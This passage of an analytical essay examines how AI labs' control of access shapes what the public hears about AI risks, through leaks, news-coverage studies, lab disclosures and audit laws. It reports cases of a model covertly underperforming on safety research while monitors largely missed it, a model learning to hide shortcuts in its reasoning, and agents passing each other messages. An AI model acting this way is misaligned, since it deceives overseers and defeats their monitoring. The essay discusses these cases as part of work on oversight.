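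Witnesses in lawsuits also have to answer questions. In October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about the memos he compiled against Altman, which The New Yorker later drew on. He testified that much of the material came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the memos. He also admitted that he knew some of it only second-hand, which someone leaking the memos to damage Altman would have had no reason to mention.

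In January 2026, the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered the company's future and his own wealth. OpenAI accused Musk's lawyers of quoting the notes selectively and published longer passages. Companies seldom respond to a leak by publishing the missing context.

But lawyers ask for documents that bear on the legal claim. Musk's case was about promises, ownership and control, so the documents contain a great deal about the founders' ambitions and little about how well OpenAI secures its models. Judges may also keep trade secrets sealed. Other suits cover different subjects. In 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Because someone generally has to suffer a loss before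 suing, court cases are a poor source on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

### The slant of leaks

People who leak have their own motives. A former executive may want revenge, and an employee losing an argument inside the company may hope public pressure will win it. Some lab staff own shares that could lose value on alarming news, which makes their warnings more credible. The reporter usually knows who the source is and can take this into account, but readers of an anonymous quotation have to trust the reporter's judgement, much as readers of METR's redacted assessment have to trust METR's.

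Leaks are likely to be slanted towards bad news, which could offset some of the company's own selection. In the earlier example of a lab with 400 troubling matters and 600 reassuring ones, the lab's rules let 84 troubling and 480 reassuring ones reach the public. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that insiders leak another 40 troubling matters and 6 reassuring ones. Someone who follows only the leaks will think that 87% of what happens in the lab is troubling. Someone who reads everything will put it at 124 out of 610, or about 20%, which is closer to the true 40% than the 15% in the official record. In this example, the leaks improve the overall picture despite their slant, but there are too few of them to correct it.

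Leaks also tend to be about things that are easy to explain. An August article in Fortune (2026) described burnout, missed deadlines and power shifts at Google DeepMind, drawing partly on anonymous engineers. One called it "a big internal debacle". An engineer can quickly explain a reorganisation to a reporter, and readers will recognise it from their own jobs. Few people would risk their careers to report that a monitoring tool misses one incident in ten, although that might matter more to the public.

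Staff sometimes see a problem without recognising how serious it is, as some at OpenAI did when its agents began passing each other messages. Nobody seems to have leaked this to the press before OpenAI described it in August.

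## Which risks the public hears about

Most people learn about leaks, outside tests and the labs' own reports through the news, if at all. Several teams have counted whom AI news quotes and which harms it describes, and others have counted what companies and universities test and publish. Their figures allow a rough check on the effect of access, though none of the teams set out to measure it. If access matters a great deal, the public should hear most about harms that outsiders can see for themselves and least about harms that only a lab's staff can see.

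### Who gets quoted

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on companies' products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes that contained AI. The Reuters Institute, which published the work, reports in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* that a third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as universities and six times as many as government. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

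Those figures describe the years before ChatGPT. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined The New York Times's AI articles from January to March 2024. Of the people the Times quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people it mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the Times called industry staff "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

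The sample covers only one newspaper over three months, but the Times was already suing OpenAI and Microsoft by then, so its editors were unlikely to be protecting a friendly relationship with either company. Its reporters may still have wanted interviews at other labs, but habit seems a better explanation, much like the indexing that Bennett found in political news.

CARMA, which sells media analysis to communications departments, has newer and much larger counts. Its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles from 2025, in 500 outlets across 37 markets. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic 4%. CARMA also found that chief executives make up almost half of all commentators in AI coverage and generate its most positive stories. Chief executives are among the sources that audiences trust least, while academics are the most trusted.

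Brennen and colleagues counted distinct sources, Barakat counted people quoted, and CARMA counted commentators, so comparing their figures doesn't establish that industry's share has doubled since 2018. All three do show executives far ahead of everyone else. That lead need not involve access, because a reporter can quote Sam Altman's latest post without asking OpenAI for anything.

Coverage that quotes executives is not always friendly. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 earlier studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. But Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to identify the moral of 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found a "cautionary bias" in the North American ones. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis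 of three leading US dailies, also found a cautious tone, though articles in which only developers or vendors discussed their own tools were more positive.

Coverage of AI may still be getting more negative. Doglu (2026), in *AI Reputation in Media*, reports that CARMA reviewed 3,481 articles from the third quarter of 2026 and found more fear than excitement for the first time, by 38% to 32%. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that quarter, which may have contributed. These findings count against the view that labs have charmed the press. They are weaker evidence about which risks the press chooses to cover, since a newspaper can be negative about AI every day and never mention a failed safeguard inside a lab.

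### Which harms reach the news

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described a negative effect of AI and to summarise each effect. The model picked out 16,312 articles, about two in five.

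Two of the researchers then sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand, agreeing almost perfectly, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article could fall into several groups.

| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of the articles that described a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
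| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images made without consent, help with violence | 8.3% |
| Existential | Loss of control, human extinction | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, mining for chips | 1.9% |

GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders, so Allaham and colleagues reported only the six of their twelve groups in which it had found at least 70% of the harms that the humans had. The table therefore omits a group that matters here. It covers safety failures, poor performance and disruptions of service, and a story about a lab's broken safeguard would probably belong in it.

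*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, partly fills the gap. It draws on the same news database and period, so it is not independent confirmation, but it uses a different list of harms, which GPT-4o applied much more accurately. The model averaged 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, compared with 0.60 in the global work. Among American articles that described a harm, 37% covered social, economic or environmental damage, 31% covered deliberate misuse, and 20% covered failures and limitations of AI systems.

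That 20% is hard to interpret because the category covers very different stories. In left-leaning outlets, it included complaints that users could easily break ChatGPT's guardrails, and in right-leaning ones it included warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. Anyone with an account can test the guardrails. A model's records can't show whether AI will wipe out humanity, though they might show behaviour that makes it more or less likely. Readers learn little about what happens inside a lab from either kind of story.

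Outlets' politics also affected which harms they covered. Outlets on the right were the most likely to cover misuse (43% of their articles) and the least likely to cover social, economic and environmental damage (26%, compared with 37% on the left). Some of their misuse stories were about governments making AI "woke". Outlets on the left and right were covering the same labs, and presumably dealing with much the same press offices, so access cannot easily explain the difference.

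Both samples probably under-represent the reporters with the most access to AI companies. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading most of the articles they had identified, leaving 17.5% of them in the six-country study and 26% in the global study. Many of the newspapers that labs court most, including The New York Times, the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal, have paywalls. Both samples also end in October 2024, before METR investigated incidents inside four companies and before the Hugging Face attack. No comparable count of harms seems to exist for 2025 or 2026.

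### What gets tested and published

A reporter who wants to write about bias in a chatbot needs someone to have measured it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Each was scored from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A vague claim to have checked for bias earned 1, a bare test result earned 2, and a result with enough detail to understand it earned 3.

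Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outside work averaged 2.64. The gap is real, but the sampling method inflates it. The team found outside work by searching for each subject, so an outside paper on bias was included because it measured bias. Company release reports were included whatever they covered, and they scored 0 on every subject they left out. A fairer reading is that outsiders who study a social harm describe it carefully, while developers often skip it.

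Changes over time are more informative because they compare developers with themselves. In the third quarter of 2022, the four models in the sample averaged 2.25 for reporting on environmental costs. Three years later, eleven models averaged 0.18. Meta reported in detail on bias in its early Llama models but only vaguely on bias in its latest. Across all developers, reporting on bias partly recovered in the last quarter examined, so its decline is less certain than the decline in environmental reporting.

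Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that build models. One, at a company, said that firms "don't want to make themselves look bad" over the environment, and so report nothing. Another said that the political climate had made bias something to downplay. Ten volunteers cannot represent the industry, but they were describing their own employers. The companies stopped publishing figures they had once published, so nobody had to refuse a journalist or redact an evaluator's report.

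Outsiders could supply some of the missing information by testing released models for bias, but they could not measure the electricity used to train them, and almost none had studied the labour behind the training data. They also preferred to test famous models, so a little-used model could be as biased as ChatGPT and attract no attention, even if its developer had done nothing to keep testers away.

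*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An OpenAI model classified 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received a share of the credit.

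The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended, and on testing models before release. The universities' work dealt far more with ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with risky uses, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found matches in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. No paper in either group dealt with people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them.

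These percentages sound worse than they are because they are shares of all generative AI papers, including purely technical ones, and because keyword searches miss papers that use other words. Comparing university and company papers is more informative. University papers were nearly three times as likely as company papers to cover misinformation, while company papers were twice as likely to cover errors such as invented facts. Companies have an obvious reason to study invented facts, since customers complain about them. Both groups rarely covered persuasion and flattery, and did so at about the same rate.

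Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, an "x-risk" ideology (a preoccupation with threats to human existence), and a lack of access to records of how people use AI. The access argument is strongest for persuasion and addiction, which outsiders can hardly study without seeing long conversations. It is weaker for misinformation and medicine, where universities can run their own tests. If universities had made full use of that freedom, their share would probably have been well above 6%.

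### Sorting risks by where the evidence lies

Evidence of a risk can come from the people it harms, from a model that anyone can test, or only from a lab's own records. For each case, the table compares what should happen if access matters a great deal with what the counts show.

| Where the evidence lies | Examples | What the access account predicts | What the counts show |
|---|---|---|---|
| With users and victims | Harm from chatbots, deepfakes, copied books | Wide coverage, whatever the labs want | The news favours jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination |
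| In released models | Bias, invented facts, guardrails that fail | Outsiders publish the bad results | Outsiders report in detail, mostly on popular models |
| Inside the lab | Behaviour of unreleased models, failed safeguards, security breaches, pressure to ship | Little coverage, often late and on the lab's terms | Nobody has counted these separately |

A subject can reach the public quickly when victims can tell their own stories, as with harm to chatbot users. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* collected 71 news articles, published over four months from September 2025, about 36 cases of psychiatric harm. The study's coders judged 29 of the headlines alarmist. Reporters could cover these cases using families, doctors or court filings as sources, without the company's help.

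But 36 cases cannot show how common the problem is, because only the company sees everyone's conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than half a million people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It published that figure voluntarily and warned that such conversations are hard to detect. The public learned about the harm from victims but depended on OpenAI to estimate its scale. Similarly, in copyright disputes, an author can recognise a copied passage but usually needs a court to find out which books a company downloaded.

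The environment falls between the categories because a lab can hide how much power a training run used but cannot hide a data centre from its neighbours. In 2022–2024, environmental harm appeared in fewer than 2% of the articles that described a harm, while companies were disclosing less about it. The AI Now Institute's *Press* page records that data centres had become an issue Americans voted on by the November 2026 elections. Local opposition and electricity bills put data centres in the news without the labs' figures, but voters still lacked those figures when they debated the subject.

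The table's top row also needs a caution, because much of the coverage of jobs and deception concerned things AI might do, such as replacing workers. Reporters can write about these possibilities without a victim, a test or a lab's permission. Existential risk, the most extreme example, appeared in about four times as many articles as environmental damage, even though it is hypothetical and people can see the data centres near their homes. If visibility alone decided coverage, environmental damage would have appeared in more articles than existential risk.

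The bottom row cannot settle the argument, because counting articles about hidden failures would show nothing without a count of the failures. The known cases are few, and include the Hugging Face attack, the incidents in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and the fears that staff described to Axios. In each case, someone with inside evidence had a reason and the freedom to speak. That fits the access account, but these cases do not show how many others stayed hidden.

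### When labs report their own failures

The best evidence against the view that access shapes which risks the public hears about is that labs sometimes publish damaging findings that no outsider was about to discover. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. To test this, the company gave the model matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when they were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research, and it did not disclose that it was holding back.

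This bad news is hard to turn into advertising. AI companies expect to rely on their models for much of their safety research, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem. OpenAI reported that the gap grew during training and that it had not found the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, so OpenAI was also admitting that its newer model was worse in this respect. As a partial excuse, it said that the model seemed to have ethical doubts about some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and that openly refusing those would arguably have been right.

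Google made a similar disclosure that October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61% less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to stop mentioning some shortcuts it was still taking. Outsiders do not see training runs, so only Google could have known this.

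Both disclosures had some benefit for the companies. Google used its mistake to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, and the same document reported that Gemini 4 Argon had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. Researchers also respect colleagues who publish failures, so a lab that wants to recruit them has a reason to allow it. These benefits do not make the findings less damaging, and both disclosures are evidence against the view that labs publish only flattering results.

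Both cases concern how models behave, an established research subject. The labs have been less forthcoming about how their managers behave. The main exception is OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face attack, which came after outsiders had already published part of the story. The public has learned about pressure to ship mostly from former staff, lawsuits and leaks. Labs plausibly under-report their own decisions more than their models' faults, but with so few cases this is only a guess.

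Strauss and colleagues found that about 16% of generative AI papers from the companies they studied were about safety or reliability, compared with 12% of those from universities. The companies published most about what their researchers could study in a model before release, and little about what happened after the model went on sale.

### Do catastrophic warnings work as advertising?

Some critics think the public hears too much about disaster from the labs, because such warnings make the labs' products sound powerful. The warnings may also persuade governments to write rules that only rich companies can follow. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion from a share sale, at a $2 trillion valuation, in the same week that its chief executive called for slower development. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has repeatedly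 dismissed such calls as "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape regulation in their favour.

Nielsen cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that stories about extinction divert attention from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction. Khlaaf notes that the field of risk assessment already has rigorous standards that AI companies could use.

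These critics make several claims, and the evidence differs for each. Little evidence supports the claim that the warnings are insincere. Gavin Baker, an investor who opposes leaving a few people in control of AI, told followers that Dario Amodei was surely sincere, though the proposals would also help Anthropic's business. Leaks are a better test of sincerity than public statements, because people at a company that was only pretending to worry would be calmer in private. The employees who spoke to Axios described people who were more alarmed in private than in public. Self-interest can still affect which sincere beliefs a company publicizes.

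Another claim is that warnings help sales. Olson describes suggestive timing, and investors may well read danger as a sign of power. But global markets dipped after the call for a pause, as traders considered what a slowdown would cost. CARMA found that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not earned it much coverage in 2025, or substantially more positive coverage than its rivals. This finding weakens the claim but doesn't refute it, because newspaper coverage is a poor measure of sales to businesses and the figures predate Claude Mythos. In Ding's model, a warning encourages rivals to speed up, which gives leading labs a reason to say less.

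Two findings count against the claim that talk of AI catastrophe crowds out other risks. Among articles in the global sample from 2022 to 2024 that described a harm, 7.2% mentioned an existential harm and 50.6% mentioned a societal one. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people, showing participants headlines about catastrophe, present-day harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present-day harms, which remained their greater concern.

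That experiment measured readers' opinions just after they saw some headlines. It cannot show whether an editor who runs an extinction story has one fewer reporter free to look into hiring software, or whether a legislature has time for both issues. The critics may be right on both points. The results could also be different now, because the labs have issued many more warnings since October 2024 and had more alarming incidents to warn about.

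Readers can judge a company's warning better by the evidence the lab has published for it, since the company's motive does not show whether the warning is true. Outsiders were eventually able to test Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview. A general statement that AI might end the world gives them nothing comparable to test, and the lab discloses very little by making it.

### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

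Even if no reporter feared losing an interview, the public would still know more about chatbot tragedies than about failed safeguards, because of editors' ideas of what is newsworthy, newsrooms' lack of technical expertise and the labs' secrecy around security. A story about a monitoring tool with a high error rate, for example, has no victim, conflict or famous person.

These causes also interact with access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of serious problems inside a lab become public somewhere, and that newspapers report a tenth of those. Readers would then hear about 3% of the problems. If the lab were completely open and newspapers still reported a tenth, readers would hear about 10%. If access stayed the same but newspapers reported half of what was already public, readers would hear about 15%. Whether access is the main obstacle therefore depends on how much of the bad news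 already in public documents goes unreported, which nobody knows.

Researchers could measure what share of the serious findings AI labs publish gets newspaper coverage. They could list every adverse finding in the system cards and risk reports that the major labs have published since 2025. Experts who did not know what the press had covered would rate how serious each finding was, and other coders would note whether it involved a victim and how technical it was. The researchers would then check which findings reached a general newspaper within a month. Anyone can download these documents, so if newspapers missed most of the serious findings, the cause would lie in their newsrooms and not in a lack of access.

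The same list could show whether outlets neglect dull but serious findings because editors mainly want drama or because reporters lack expertise. Outlets with specialist AI reporters should cover many more of these findings than other outlets if expertise is the problem, and about as many if editors mainly want drama.

Reporters who are about to leave the AI beat offer a way to test whether fear of losing access affects coverage, because they have less reason to fear losing it while little else changes. Under the repeated-exchange model, a reporter with only a few months left on the beat should publish more of the minor criticism that others hold back. News values, expertise and security secrecy give no reason to expect such a change. Researchers could compare each departing reporter's last articles with their earlier ones and with those of colleagues who stayed. They would have to exclude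 reporters leaving for a job at a lab, who have a new reason to be kind, and those who did not know in advance that they were leaving.

Secrecy justified by security is harder to test, because only the lab and the evaluator can see what the lab cut. But once a company has fixed a flaw or rivals have published the same method, it could release the passage it cut, and outside experts could judge whether it ever contained anything a criminal or competitor could have used. This test would need the lab's agreement, while the count of system cards and the comparison of departing reporters need only public documents and a news archive.

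## Laws and contract terms that reduce dependence

People who need access to an AI lab would depend on it less if it could not suppress unfavorable results, choose who gets access, remove material from their reports or punish them afterwards. Different laws and contract terms address each of these powers. Regulators have tried similar rules in medicine, pollution control and social media, so there is some evidence about what works, but very little of it comes from AI.

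### Registers that expose missing results

A register requires researchers to announce a study before they know its result. Anyone can then notice if the result never appears or if the paper emphasises a different measure from the one announced.

The best-known evidence that registering studies changes what researchers report comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

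A heart trial may record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and much else, and one of these may improve by chance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on something other than their main measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, they could have reported success in about half of these trials, close to the earlier rate.

This comparison cannot show how much of the drop was due to registration, because other changes around 2000 could also explain it. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling, and better routine care had left less benefit for a new drug to add. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had won their funding before the US register opened in 2000, so registration could not have improved their original design,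 though it could have stopped researchers from switching measures at the end.

Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials of the same treatment, which avoided the problem of comparing different eras. Trials not registered in advance gave estimates about 19% more favourable on average, with a plausible range from 35% more favourable to 2% less. The effect is probably real but smaller than the heart trials suggest, and this study cannot rule out no effect.

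Registers also need enforcement. Leading journals made advance registration a condition of publication in 2005, yet Dechartres and colleagues found that researchers had registered only 69 of the 133 trials in their sample that began after that on time. Registering a trial also doesn't guarantee that its results come out. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero noted in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (2009) that most registered cancer trials remained unpublished. US law later required many trials to post results within a year of finishing, but Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) that only 41% had met the deadline. Still, *The relationship between study findings and publication outcome in anesthesia research* compared studies presented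 at conferences in 2001–2004 and 2010–2016, and found that the publishing advantage of positive results had shrunk markedly but not disappeared.

AI researchers have begun to draft protocols and standards for something similar. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering an AI evaluation in advance and then reporting it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for what model reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a shared collection of results in a common format. A common format makes published results easier to compare, but readers can learn that a result went unpublished only if the evaluation was registered in advance.

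An entry in a register of AI tests would need to record the decision the test will inform, the model version, the method, the planned number of attempts, and the score that would count as dangerous. After the test, the lab would add the result and any change of plan. Much of this matches ISED's advice on what evaluators should report, which also includes limitations and conflicts of interest.

Which version of a model is tested matters because a lab may test many. MINT Lab's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* cites research showing that Meta privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Readers who knew this would have been warier of the second-place ranking Meta advertised.

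Labs could keep sensitive entries sealed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. A lab could also publish only a hash of its test plan until the text is safe to release, as Anthropic did with unfixed software flaws. The number of entries would still be public, so readers could tell how many results were missing.

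### Audits and access required by law

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, making it the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the bill.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an independent auditor every year if it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor may see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Penalties are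 up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The auditor checks compliance with the Act, which mostly means checking whether the company follows a safety framework it wrote itself. A company with lax thresholds could pass by keeping to them. But the Act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could in principle object to a system card that reported only the best three of ten tests.

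Illinois, like California, sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at roughly 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The audits would therefore focus on dangers that outsiders can hardly see, and would leave out bias and harm to individual chatbot users. Brundage and colleagues want broader audits that also cover risks such as addiction and self-harm.

State officials may not see much more than the public does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to read the unredacted report. Auditors are also scarce. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), Malackowski and Malackowski argue that the law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist.

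California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that neither law requires an audit, although developers must describe how they use third parties. This duty is weak because a lab can meet it without saying which third parties it turned away.

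The incident-reporting rules might not have made the Hugging Face attack public. Illinois will give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. But the attack injured nobody, and the only Illinois category that might fit covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have decided for itself whether the attack met that definition. Any report would have gone to officials and been exempt from Illinois's freedom-of-information law. Illinois's first public summary of incidents, without company names, is due by January 2029.

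Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risks. The code allows exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also allowed the European Commission to test such models itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and to fine companies that refuse access. These experts would not need the company's invitation, but the public might still learn little if the Commission kept their findings confidential.

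Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives independent researchers a clearer right to company data, though it covers very large online platforms and search engines rather than AI models as such. Researchers apply to a national regulator instead of the company. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial stake, disclose who funds the research, can protect the data, and will publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request only if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would create serious security problems or expose confidential information such as trade secrets.

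Platforms must also publish an overview of the data they hold, which would have helped the academics who studied Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and had to guess what to ask for. The procedure for requesting non-public data opened only in October 2025, so it is too early to judge the research it produces. Companies have resisted a simpler part of Article 40, which covers publicly visible data and has applied for longer. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such data too hard to obtain. That December, it fined X €120 million under the same law, partly for obstructing researchers.

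| Rule | Takes effect | What it gives outsiders | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No right of entry, but the lab must describe its use of third parties | The lab |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | The lab |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Materials needed for a yearly check on compliance | The lab, but not a firm with a financial interest in it |
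| EU code of practice | Voluntary, since 2025 | A chance to test models that pose systemic risks | The lab |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement since August 2026 | Access to a model for the Commission or its experts | The Commission |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Non-public data since October 2025 | Platform data for approved research | A national regulator |

Laws that require labs to give outsiders access mostly let the labs choose the outsiders. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits to those under the Digital Services Act, where platforms also hire and pay their own auditors.

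### Choosing and paying the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

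Because the experiment combined several changes, it cannot show how much of the effect came from the change in payment. Spot checks would also be less useful for AI, since nobody can verify that a model's catastrophic risk is "low" the way a technician can remeasure a chimney's smoke. Still, this is the most direct evidence that auditors report differently when the company under audit no longer chooses and pays them.

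Illinois adopted only part of this system. A developer may pay its auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which sells consulting work based on Claude, could audit Anthropic.

Miles Brundage, who now leads the auditing institute AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI refuses cash from frontier labs and their executives, according to MINT Lab, but accepts free use of several labs' models. Illinois plans to divide the cost of administering its law among large developers, and a state could raise money for auditors in the same way.

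Lawmakers elsewhere are considering less complete versions. DLA Piper reports that the draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organisations that labs hire as auditors. That would exclude the least qualified firms but still let a lab choose the friendliest licensed one. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, and Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026) mentions a New York bill that would add outside verification to the state's rules.

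### Terms that protect the report

Contracts can limit a lab's control over what evaluators publish about it, even before any law does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators inside a lab have the same access as employees doing similar work, and that the lab give its reasons whenever it refuses a request. The lab would have a limited time to correct factual errors and could redact narrow kinds of sensitive information, but could not cut a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The lab would then publish its response to their recommendations.

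These terms are stricter than those in the Hugging Face inquiry, where OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information. The terms of METR's November assessment of Anthropic were closer to these, since METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. After the dispute that Reuters reported in October, labs and evaluators have a more complete set of terms to negotiate over, but nobody has yet tested them all together.

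*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends keeping evaluators at labs continuously, partly because a lab that arranges reviews one at a time may invite evaluators when it expects good news. U.S. regulators similarly station at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Long stays can make inspectors too friendly with the people they inspect, a concern critics also raised about embedded reporters. The paper therefore suggests rotating staff, having colleagues outside the lab review the findings, and making evaluators wait before they take a job at the lab or a competitor.

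Illinois will require a company that redacts a document it must publish to describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as it can without revealing what it removed. This duty will cover both audit reports and the company's own safety documents. It would not cover a report that METR published itself, so evaluators would still need a contract that lets them disclose redactions. Such a duty would have changed the drug literature, where papers rarely mentioned the sponsor's control. Nobody seems to have measured whether it makes companies redact less.

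Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits, which would let readers see how far an auditor had to take the company's word. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop holding, such as after a major model update.

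Some disputes about secrecy may have technical solutions. In a pilot published in August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from its users. Google could not see the test questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers needed to copy it. The protection slowed the computation by less than 5%, and most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because Google's services helped verify that the enclave was genuine.

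AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the results, and neither published a safety score. The pilot was meant to show that the method worked, so the lack of a published score isn't evidence that Google suppressed a bad result. But the pilot shows that resolving a lab's security objection to a test doesn't guarantee that the public will learn anything about the model.

### Legal protection for testers

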